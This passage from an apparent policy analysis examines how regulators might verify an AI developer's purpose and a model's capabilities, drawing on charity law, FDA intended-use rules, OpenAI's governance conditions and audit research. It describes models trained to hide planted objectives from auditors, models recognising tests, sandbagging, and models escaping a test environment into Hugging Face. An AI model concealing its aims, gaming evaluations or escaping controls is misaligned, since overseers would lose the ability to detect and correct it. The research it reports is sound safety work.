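For a 2015 study, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent watchdog within the IRS, looked up the articles of a representative sample of 408 approved organizations in 20 states that post articles online for free. According to ThinkAdvisor (2016), 37 percent failed the organizational test. The purpose clause was inadequate in 30 percent of the sample and the dissolution clause in 23 percent, so about 16 percent failed on both. In a second sample, of 337 organizations, 42 percent failed. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Research Study #4* put the failure rate at 46 percent in 2019, or 159 of 347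 organizations. Each rate has a margin of error of about five points, so the rate probably rose between the first study and the last.

The IRS's own check found that it approves 95 percent of applications on the short form, but only 77 percent when it first asks for documents or basic information. In 2018, the IRS added a space for applicants to describe their mission or main activities in up to 255 characters (Stokeld, 2020, *Many Groups Granted Tax-Exempt Status Don't Qualify*). A description that short can't show whether the articles contain the right clauses.

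A missing dissolution clause is poor evidence of bad conduct, since many founders of small groups have probably never heard of one. The IRS has defended the short form by pointing out that an organization's status also depends on how it operates. The Taxpayer Advocate Service agrees, but replies that the documents come first and that mistakes in them can have consequences. It reports that one approved organization's articles would have given its assets to the person who registered it.

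There is less evidence about what organizations actually do. About a third of the 15,000 organizations that the IRS approved through its short form, Form 1023-EZ, in 2014 later lost their exemption automatically because they had not filed required returns. The IRS also approved 56 fraudulent organizations through the form, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Additional Skepticism of Form 1023-EZ*.

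Officials can rarely apply the operational test, because they have to investigate each organization separately. The IRS examines well under 1 percent of exempt organizations' returns each year. State attorneys general also supervise charities, but a 2016 survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted only about 355 full-time-equivalent state staff overseeing more than a million charities. Almost a third of the offices had less than one full-time post.

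A regulator enforcing a purpose-based AI law would have far fewer organizations to check than a charity regulator does, perhaps five to ten at the frontier. But charities apply to be covered, and most AI developers would want to avoid coverage. A charity can correct a faulty purpose clause and keep its exemption, but a developer could escape the AI law by deleting the purpose clause that made the law apply to it.

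### Reports by benefit corporations

Benefit corporations must report on their stated purpose. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefits Reports*, collected data by hand on early benefit corporations and found that fewer than 10 percent had complied. Most of the corporations studied were small and subject to new laws, so some owners may not have known about the requirement.

Reporting duties vary by state. New York requires a benefit corporation to send shareholders a report within 120 days of the end of each financial year and to post it on its website (Public.Law, *N.Y. Business Corporation Law Section 1708*). Delaware does not require companies to publish their reports. In Minnesota, a company that fails to file its report with the state loses its benefit status. That penalty deters only companies that want the status, and xAI gave up its status voluntarily.

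A published report may not show whether an organization pursues its stated purpose. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is organized around five goals, including that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved" and that everyone shares AI's benefits. An outsider could check whether Anthropic ran the programmes it lists under each goal, but would find it much harder to check whether the company would have run them anyway for commercial reasons, or what it gave up to run them.

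### How the FDA infers intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to judge purpose because American law defines a medical device partly by what its maker intends it for. Software counts as a device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Since 2016 the law has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The maker of a mental-health chatbot can therefore avoid FDA review if the product really is for wellness, which gives makers of other chatbots a reason to claim the same purpose.

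FDA regulations refer to the "objective intent" of whoever is responsible for a product's labelling. Officials can infer it from the company's claims, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Suppose Kestrel sells a version of its assistant as a companion for stressful days. An official could proceed like this:

1. Read the claims. FDA guidance accepts claims about relaxation and stress management as wellness claims, but a claim to treat an anxiety disorder is medical.
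2. Use the app. If it asks the nine questions that doctors use to screen for depression, scores the answers and chooses therapy exercises to match, the design suggests treatment.
3. Look at how Kestrel sells it. Advertisements aimed at people who search for "depression treatment" would suggest the same, as would sales to psychiatric clinics.
4. Consider the risk. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against many low-risk products, so a finding of medical intent does not always lead to review.

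The official could conclude that Kestrel intends to treat depression even if the app never mentions depression. The FDA took this approach in July 2025 with Whoop, which makes fitness wristbands. Whoop described its blood-pressure feature as a wellness tool, but the agency said in a warning letter that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Whoop disagreed, and the following January the FDA revised its guidance to let some wearables estimate blood pressure as wellness products, although the technology had not changed.

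Companies have a strong incentive to choose the wellness label. Woebot closed its therapy chatbot in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorization. When an FDA advisory committee discussed mental-health chatbots that November, the agency had not authorized any that used generative AI, although chatbots sold for companionship or stress relief were already widely available.

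The method also works poorly for general assistants. Many people confide in them about depression, but the developers neither advertise them for treatment nor design them mainly for it. The FDA is reluctant to infer intent from use alone. Under a 2021 amendment, a company's knowledge that doctors are using its approved product in a new way does not by itself show that the company intends that use. The European Commission's draft guidelines would instead hold the provider of a broadly marketed assistant responsible for uses it failed to exclude.

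An FDA official can do most of this work from outside the company by reading advertisements and using the product. These methods would not help a regulator find out whether Kestrel's founders were trying to build a superhuman AI, because the company has no such product.

### What a company mainly does

The Investment Company Act of 1940 regulates mutual funds and similar businesses, and it uses two tests to distinguish them from ordinary companies that own shares. A company that meets either test is an investment company. The first test is whether the company is, or holds itself out as, "engaged primarily" in investing in securities. The second is whether it is in the business of owning securities and "investment securities" make up more than 40 percent of its assets, excluding cash and government bonds.

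Suppose Kestrel has assets of $500 million, including $150 million in cash and government bonds and $150 million in minority stakes in other companies. The calculation is

150 ÷ (500 − 150) = 42.9 percent

so it fails the numerical test. If it sold $17 million of the shares and bought government bonds, the figure would become 133 ÷ 333, or 39.9 percent. Kestrel would then be below the line at almost no cost, though a regulator could still argue that investing was its main business.

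A company above 40 percent can also argue that it is primarily engaged in some other business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out how to judge this in its 1947 decision on the Tonopah Mining Company. Officials consider what the company tells the public, along with four factors that don't depend on how it describes itself: its history, how its officers spend their time, what it owns and where its income comes from.

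The factors can conflict. National Presto Industries, a maker of pressure cookers and ammunition, had most of its assets in securities when the SEC sued it in 2002. A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that Presto was not an investment company, partly because investors would see it as a manufacturer and its products brought in most of its income. The case took almost five years, which is a long time in AI development.

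The SEC has a more specific rule for research companies, which often raise years of funding at once and hold it in securities. Under Rule 3a-8, such a company needs a board resolution that its main business is not investing, but it must also meet conditions on its accounts. For example, research must be a substantial share of its expenses, and its investment income may not exceed twice its research spending.

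An AI law could use a similar combination. The law could presume that a developer that uses more than 40 percent of its computation to train general-purpose models is pursuing general AI, unless the developer shows that its main business is something else. A regulator with the computing records could easily check the percentage. Kestrel could lower its percentage by running more of its office assistant on the same chips, just as it could buy government bonds in the example above, so the law would still need the broader test.

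### The attorneys general's conditions for OpenAI

American officials have supervised OpenAI's purpose more than any other AI developer's, through the conditions that the attorneys general of Delaware and California set for its 2025 conversion. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and OpenAI's are all of humanity. Few charities ever receive as much attention as OpenAI did. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review of more than a year, for which the state hired outside lawyers and an investment bank.

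The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions in detail. One is that the company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's. The parts that could help an outsider check compliance are these:

- The company must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
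- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

The notice requirement means an official no longer has to discover a rewording of the mission months later in a tax filing. But it applies only to the mission in the company's charter, so OpenAI can still change the wording on its website without notice. The attorney general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review transactions that require notice. The office would have to pay for its own experts to review a routine decision about whether to release a model. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and requires disputes to go to a San Francisco court.

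Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of the restructuring's critics, reviewed compliance in September 2026 and gave a verdict on 20 conditions:

| Verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

Even a coalition of determined critics could confirm compliance with only five of the conditions, a quarter of the total. Four of these are easy to check from outside, such as the location of the headquarters and the published charter. The coalition could confirm the fifth, the safety committee's power to delay a model, only because the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested two delays. The attorneys general may know much more from their meetings with OpenAI, but neither side has made the contents public.

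The directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety and security questions is the most important condition for purpose and one of the hardest to check. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI potentially noncompliant, mainly because of an incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks before the company disclosed the incident in July 2026, and had advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. This is good evidence of poor supervision but weaker evidence that directors put shareholders first, since people who cared only about safety could have made the same mistake. Minutes or emails from the time might settle the question.

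OpenAI has since met one of the conditions that was not yet due, which was to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, credits it with doing so by appointing the safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September, but faults the company for not giving the safety committee enough staff. The memorandum only obliges the company to provide whatever resources the nonprofit "reasonably requires". If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides, and almost all of its members also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had not published its first annual mission report by September 2026, but the report was not due until around the end of October.

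### Holding a developer to its own framework

SB 53 avoids the question of purpose by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and prohibiting misleading statements about their compliance. In principle, an outsider can check compliance using only the framework and the facts of what the developer did. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was an early test of this approach.

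The two sides agreed on many of the facts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* confirms that this was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability at launch, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The disputed safeguards are meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI said its framework did not require them for a model without long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods), and it did not claim to have applied them.

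The dispute was therefore partly about wording. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI itself called the framework ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the text did not look ambiguous. The timing counts against OpenAI, since nobody could have used the clarification to judge the launch in advance. (Calvin also signed the Not For Private Gain review, so the two criticisms are not fully independent.)

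They also disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had found none, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Without an agreed measurement, neither OpenAI nor an outsider could show whether OpenAI had kept its promise. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

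Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 asks developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and to be honest about it. A developer can also change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the original, which OpenAI has kept. For example, the original covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the new one mostly covers models it releases. If the critics are right, OpenAI moved its legal obligation to weaker promises without withdrawing the stronger ones. That would be similar to a fund manager moving a fund to a less demanding class while still describing it as green.

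The California Attorney General has since sued OpenAI. The November announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes accusations that the company made deceptive safety claims and created a public nuisance. To prove deception, the state can compare what OpenAI said with what it did, without proving what the company ultimately wants to build.

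### Outside auditors

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It had no deadlines until early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance.

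The commitments set no date for completing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. They also concern whether models are safe, not what the company is trying to build. An auditor could check every control at Kestrel without reading the plans for its next model. But the auditors would gain access to staff and systems, and a later law could have them ask about purpose too, which would cost less than creating a new inspectorate.

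OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, and when the assessors may publish. Employees often know what a project is for even when no document records it. However, the assessors study how models behave, which may not reveal the developer's purpose because a model can pursue something its developer never intended.

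### Records that could show what a developer is pursuing

Proving that a developer is trying to build superhuman AI would require internal records. No single kind would be enough:

| Record | Who can obtain it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets and accounts | Tax auditors and major investors; the public in part, if the company is listed | Costs moved to another heading, and spending that serves several aims |
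| Computing logs | Cloud companies, for rented chips; officials with a subpoena | What a training run is for, and chips nobody disclosed |
| Hiring | Anyone, through job advertisements and American visa filings | Vague job titles, contractors and staff moved from other projects |
| Plans, board minutes and emails | Courts, officials with a subpoena and whistleblowers | Anything people agreed on without writing it down |

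Officials are already using some of these powers. In September 2026 the California attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Both investigations concern possible harm to the public, but an official checking whether a purpose-based trigger applied would need the power to demand records before anything had gone wrong.

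Budgets are a poor guide to purpose because companies with different aims buy similar things. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have different legal structures but all promise to benefit humanity, and concludes that each ultimately resolves conflicts in favour of its financial interests. One reason is the rising cost of training and running models. But a company that sincerely believed its models would benefit humanity would also have to raise billions for chips. Spending distinguishes between the two motives only when a company has to choose between money and part of its mission.

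The same problem arises with Kestrel, whose $1.2 billion research budget, rented chips and new researchers would fit either a better writing assistant or a superhuman AI. Its tests of whether a training run has succeeded would be better evidence. If managers judge each new model by how well it edits letters, they are probably building a writing assistant, but if they judge it by how much AI research it can do alone, and pay bonuses when it improves, they probably have a larger aim.

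Even a fairly good test would misclassify some companies. Suppose 20 companies spend enough to be candidates and eight of them are pursuing superhuman AI. If investigators correctly identify three quarters of each group, they will find six of the eight and miss two, and they will wrongly flag three of the other twelve. A third of the nine companies they flag would not be pursuing superhuman AI.

Founders who expect an investigation can also stop writing things down. Financial regulators have dealt with this by making record-keeping a separate duty. Since 2021 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission have fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion for failing to archive business messages that staff sent on WhatsApp and other private channels. The regulators did not have to prove what the missing messages contained. Under a similar duty, Kestrel would have to keep its research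 plans and records of what it used its chips for. A gap in them would be an offence whatever its founders were trying to build.

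## Experiments on detecting an AI system's objectives and measuring its capabilities

A regulator could examine the AI system a company built, as well as budgets and emails, which are evidence about the people who run the company. A law could apply to any system that pursues a forbidden objective or has a forbidden ability, and a developer could not escape it by rewriting its charter. Enforcing such a law would require measuring the objective or the ability, and researchers have begun to test how well that works.

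### Medical advice from models told not to give it

A provider can formally rule out a use even though its system is still capable of it. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested this in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, using the FDA's rules for software that advises clinicians. Under the guidance they used, such software is a medical device if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency, but not if it offers general recommendations whose basis the clinician can check.

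They gave the same opening instructions to the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. The model was to act as a support tool in a doctor's office. The FDA had not authorized it, so it had to avoid specific directives. Each model then received three requests in turn:

1. advice on preventive care for an invented patient
2. help with an emergency, which was cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or an opioid overdose
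3. a plea from a user who claimed to be an intern and not to know what to do

With five medical specialties and five repetitions, each model answered each request 25 times. These are the shares of final answers that amounted to device-like advice:

| Request | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 36% |

The instructions worked for routine questions but failed in emergencies. In four of its preventive-care answers, Llama 3 began to give device-like advice, then replaced the text with a refusal. Weissman and colleagues intended the intern's plea to make the models break the rules, but it produced fewer violations than the plain request for help.

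The failure was more legal than medical, because all the advice was clinically appropriate. Some of it, such as giving naloxone for an overdose, is what a bystander should do, but other suggestions, such as inserting an intravenous catheter, suited only trained staff. The models are more than two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Still, the experiment shows that a sentence about regulatory status can leave a model's ability in place. An official who inferred intended use from advertising and design, as the FDA does, might never see these answers.

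Weissman and colleagues suggested that regulators could authorize general decision support without tying it to one disease, or assess the firm instead of each product. They warned that assessing the firm, which resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal for frontier developers, might not guarantee safety. The journal version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), concluded that such models may need regulation if hospitals formally deploy them.

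Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is in effect an unregulated medical device because its intended use already includes diagnosis from symptoms. If they are right, the FDA could act based on the product's intended use alone, without testing the model.

### Finding an objective that researchers planted

To test whether auditors can discover a system's objective, researchers need a system whose objective they already know. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model with a reward-hacking objective, meaning that it aimed to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it. They also trained it to conceal this objective under questioning. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and that three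 found the objective.

Success by three out of four teams is encouraging, but with so few teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. Marks and colleagues also could not repeat the exercise with the same people, who now knew the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They made each model by giving Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available Meta model, one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another criticizes AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation, and a third encourages users to become emotionally attached to it.

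Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on 6,000 sample conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, so they added either a weaker or a stronger form of training against confession. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two strengths of training against confession, this produced 56 models. All of them still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

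The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could question the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then had to submit ten guesses. Another model counted the audit as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every target and every set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
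| Chat, plus altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the auditor's side chose | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many passages of raw text that the model continued | 58.0% |

The last three tools exploit the fact that a model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it in another role. One target, for example, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When asked to write a user's message, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated staff of different companies. The agent identified the bias in 14 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 15 of 16 on another.

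These tools helped only when a second model produced many varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to use the same techniques by itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, and in two thirds of its attempts it never tried the raw-text technique. Agents also misread Petri's summaries, which plainly described one model as increasingly enthusiastic. They mistook this for flattery and missed the behaviour.

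On models trained from documents, with the weaker concealment, five tools that read a model's internal activity raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. One of them, a sparse autoencoder, breaks that activity into features that people can name. It surfaced features about government and regulation, which helped the agent detect the hostility to AI laws in eight of 16 attempts, up from one. On models with the stronger concealment, the internal tools made the agent slightly worse.

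In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, the target's training affected the agents' success more than most of the tools did. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits of the easiest group of targets, which were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment. They succeeded in 22.2 percent of audits of the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points in the hardest group.

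The concealment in AuditBench consisted of a small set of extra weights, which a frontier developer could train for almost nothing. In the evasion condition, M would therefore be tiny, and p would be modest for a regulator that relied on audits. The main deterrent would be that such training leaves logs and the staff who ran it would know about it.

The rates could be too low or too high for real systems. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5, with a larger budget, would probably find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than an objective that emerges gradually. Most of their 14 behaviours are also habits more than objectives. Under a law about what systems pursue, an auditor who found constant flattery would still have to show what the flattery is for.

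AuditBench is also generous in allowing an auditor ten guesses, whereas a regulator would have to submit one allegation and defend it. An auditor that names one true behaviour and nine imaginary ones scores a success, so AuditBench doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse an innocent developer. Models that the researchers had altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, so auditors do get false leads.

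### Audits of models on the market

Developers now run similar audits before releasing a model. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in January 2026 that the company's pre-release methods can catch a model trained for overt sabotage, which should be easier to find than a well-concealed aim. Petri 2.0, announced around the same time, added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

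*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to look for that recognition in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a written description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information the description must contain.

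During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write that it did. In a separate trial on a deliberately misaligned model, auditing agents that had the tool outperformed those without it. The training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the numbers, not directly for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings about Opus 4.6 with independent methods.

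Auditors of a released model have no planted answer to check their findings against, so they report a judgement instead of a success rate. In July 2026 Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5, roughly the risk that the model would act harmfully against its developer's wishes, as "very low". In September Anthropic raised its assessment to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report on testing published with that model. A legislature could not easily base a trigger on the difference between "low" and "very low".

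*Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, has turned from trying to explain models completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Anthropic already monitors models in use with systems based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but in December 2026 the team judged the tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

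Lindsey also argues that the problem is urgent because monitoring has relied heavily on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In AuditBench, the best tools needed only a model's outputs. If outputs become less informative, the methods that work best today may become less effective before methods that examine a model's internals are ready to replace them.

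### Why a clean audit proves little

AuditBench could calculate success rates because Sheshadri and colleagues knew which behaviours they had planted and could check auditors' findings against them. When a model's objectives are unknown, an auditor who finds nothing cannot tell from that result whether the model is harmless or has a harmful objective that the audit missed.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and auditors find 58 percent of them and never raise a false alarm. They would flag 58 models and pass 942, of which 42 would have a hidden objective. Passing the audit would therefore lower the chance that a model has a hidden objective from 10 percent to 4.5 percent (42 ÷ 942). If auditors found only 22 percent, as in AuditBench's hardest group, passing would lower the chance to 8 percent.

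Repeating the audit helps only if a later attempt could succeed where the first one failed. None of the tools that read internal activity helped agents find the special treatment of Anthropic researchers, so running those tools a hundred more times might not have helped either. Auditors also can't test every situation, so they could miss an objective that a model pursues only when a particular government is its customer.

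Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about the field but accepts this asymmetry. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes his view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." The arithmetic above supports a slightly milder version, in which a clean audit is informative to the extent that the auditor has proven able to find problems of the relevant kind.

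A developer can still build a case from several weak pieces of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic. The argument draws on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an assessment of how Anthropic trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. The report phrases most of the supporting claims in terms of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The limitations it lists include that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

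Because of this asymmetry, a law's reach depends on who carries the burden of proof. If the government must prove that a system pursues a forbidden objective, the law will miss many systems that do. Requiring developers to prove that a system has no such objective would cover every capable model, since nobody can yet prove this.

### A test gives a lower bound on ability

Capability tests have a similar asymmetry, but a positive result is much more conclusive. If Kestrel's model breaks into a computer network during a test, it can do so, whatever anyone later argues about its purpose. If it fails, the testers have learned only that it failed with those prompts, tools and time limits. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do.

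Part of the uncertainty is chance. When a model fails in all of n independent attempts, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that its true success rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

so 100 failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 3 percent. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts at that rate would succeed about 30 times.

The formula does not cover the rest of the uncertainty, which comes from how well the testers use the model. AuditBench illustrates this because it also measured Haiku 4.5's ability as an auditing agent. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts with chat alone, and in 58 percent with a helper and the right technique. Testers who used only chat would have understated its ability by more than a third. A model or its developer may also deliberately understate the model's ability in tests.

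A developer that can't rule out a capability can apply the safeguards anyway. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, though it had not confirmed this. OpenAI made a similar decision about the cybersecurity capability of GPT-5.3-Codex.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 capabilities if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged it below CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. In September it reached the same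 judgement about Fable 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

A legislature could copy this approach by applying a duty unless the developer shows that its model lacks the ability. Kestrel would then gain nothing by leaving network intrusion untested. The drawback is over-inclusion, which had already affected Fable 5's users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 percent in August because the safeguards had stopped too much harmless work. It still barred work with both peaceful and military uses in fields such as virology and toxicology.

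### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the system card. Teams used the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements, and graders scored their reports.

Some results suggest a large effect. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports made with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

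Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 and thought there was only a small chance that this modest improvement had crossed the threshold, but objected to the method. Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have triggered the threshold, and Mowshowitz wrote that such decisions come down to "vibes", though most turn out well. At some point a model will overcome the present weaknesses, and Mowshowitz was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

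The doubt seems justified, because the estimated time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next while the feasibility scores stayed low, and nobody had said beforehand which measure would decide the matter. A law could fix that by setting a threshold, such as a feasibility score of 5 out of 10. The score would still depend on the graders, and a model could improve suddenly from 3 to 8.

The same commentary describes a dispute over a less settled threshold. The evaluator METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, and Mowshowitz objected. According to the August *Risk Report*, Anthropic had recently revised its thresholds for both AI research and new weapons. If a statute relies on such thresholds, as SB 53 in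 effect does, revising them also changes what triggers the statute's obligations.

### From a model's ability to its effect on people

A model can answer questions about a task correctly without enabling its users to do the task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in a real laboratory to test whether models help novices do biology work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that block dangerous biology questions.

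Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

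Four people with AI models finished the task (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The data were consistent with a success rate in the AI group anywhere from a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group did better at 21 of them. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore provides weak evidence that models of that period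 had a modest effect, and it counts against a dramatic one.

The effect of AI access looks much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, and laboratory participants struggled to get correct answers about DNA assembly because the models often gave the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

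A tested-capability trigger can rely on written tests or laboratory trials, and the choice changes whom it covers. A statute that relied on written tests might have covered models in 2025 that barely helped novices in the laboratory. A statute that relied on laboratory trials would always lag behind the newest models. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 about models from the previous summer, and Anthropic issued system cards for three successive versions of Mythos or Fable between June and November. The result from Hong and colleagues therefore can't show that Mythos 5.2 is harmless when a novice uses it.

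### Access, error and cost

| | Auditing for objectives | Testing for capabilities |
|---|---|---|
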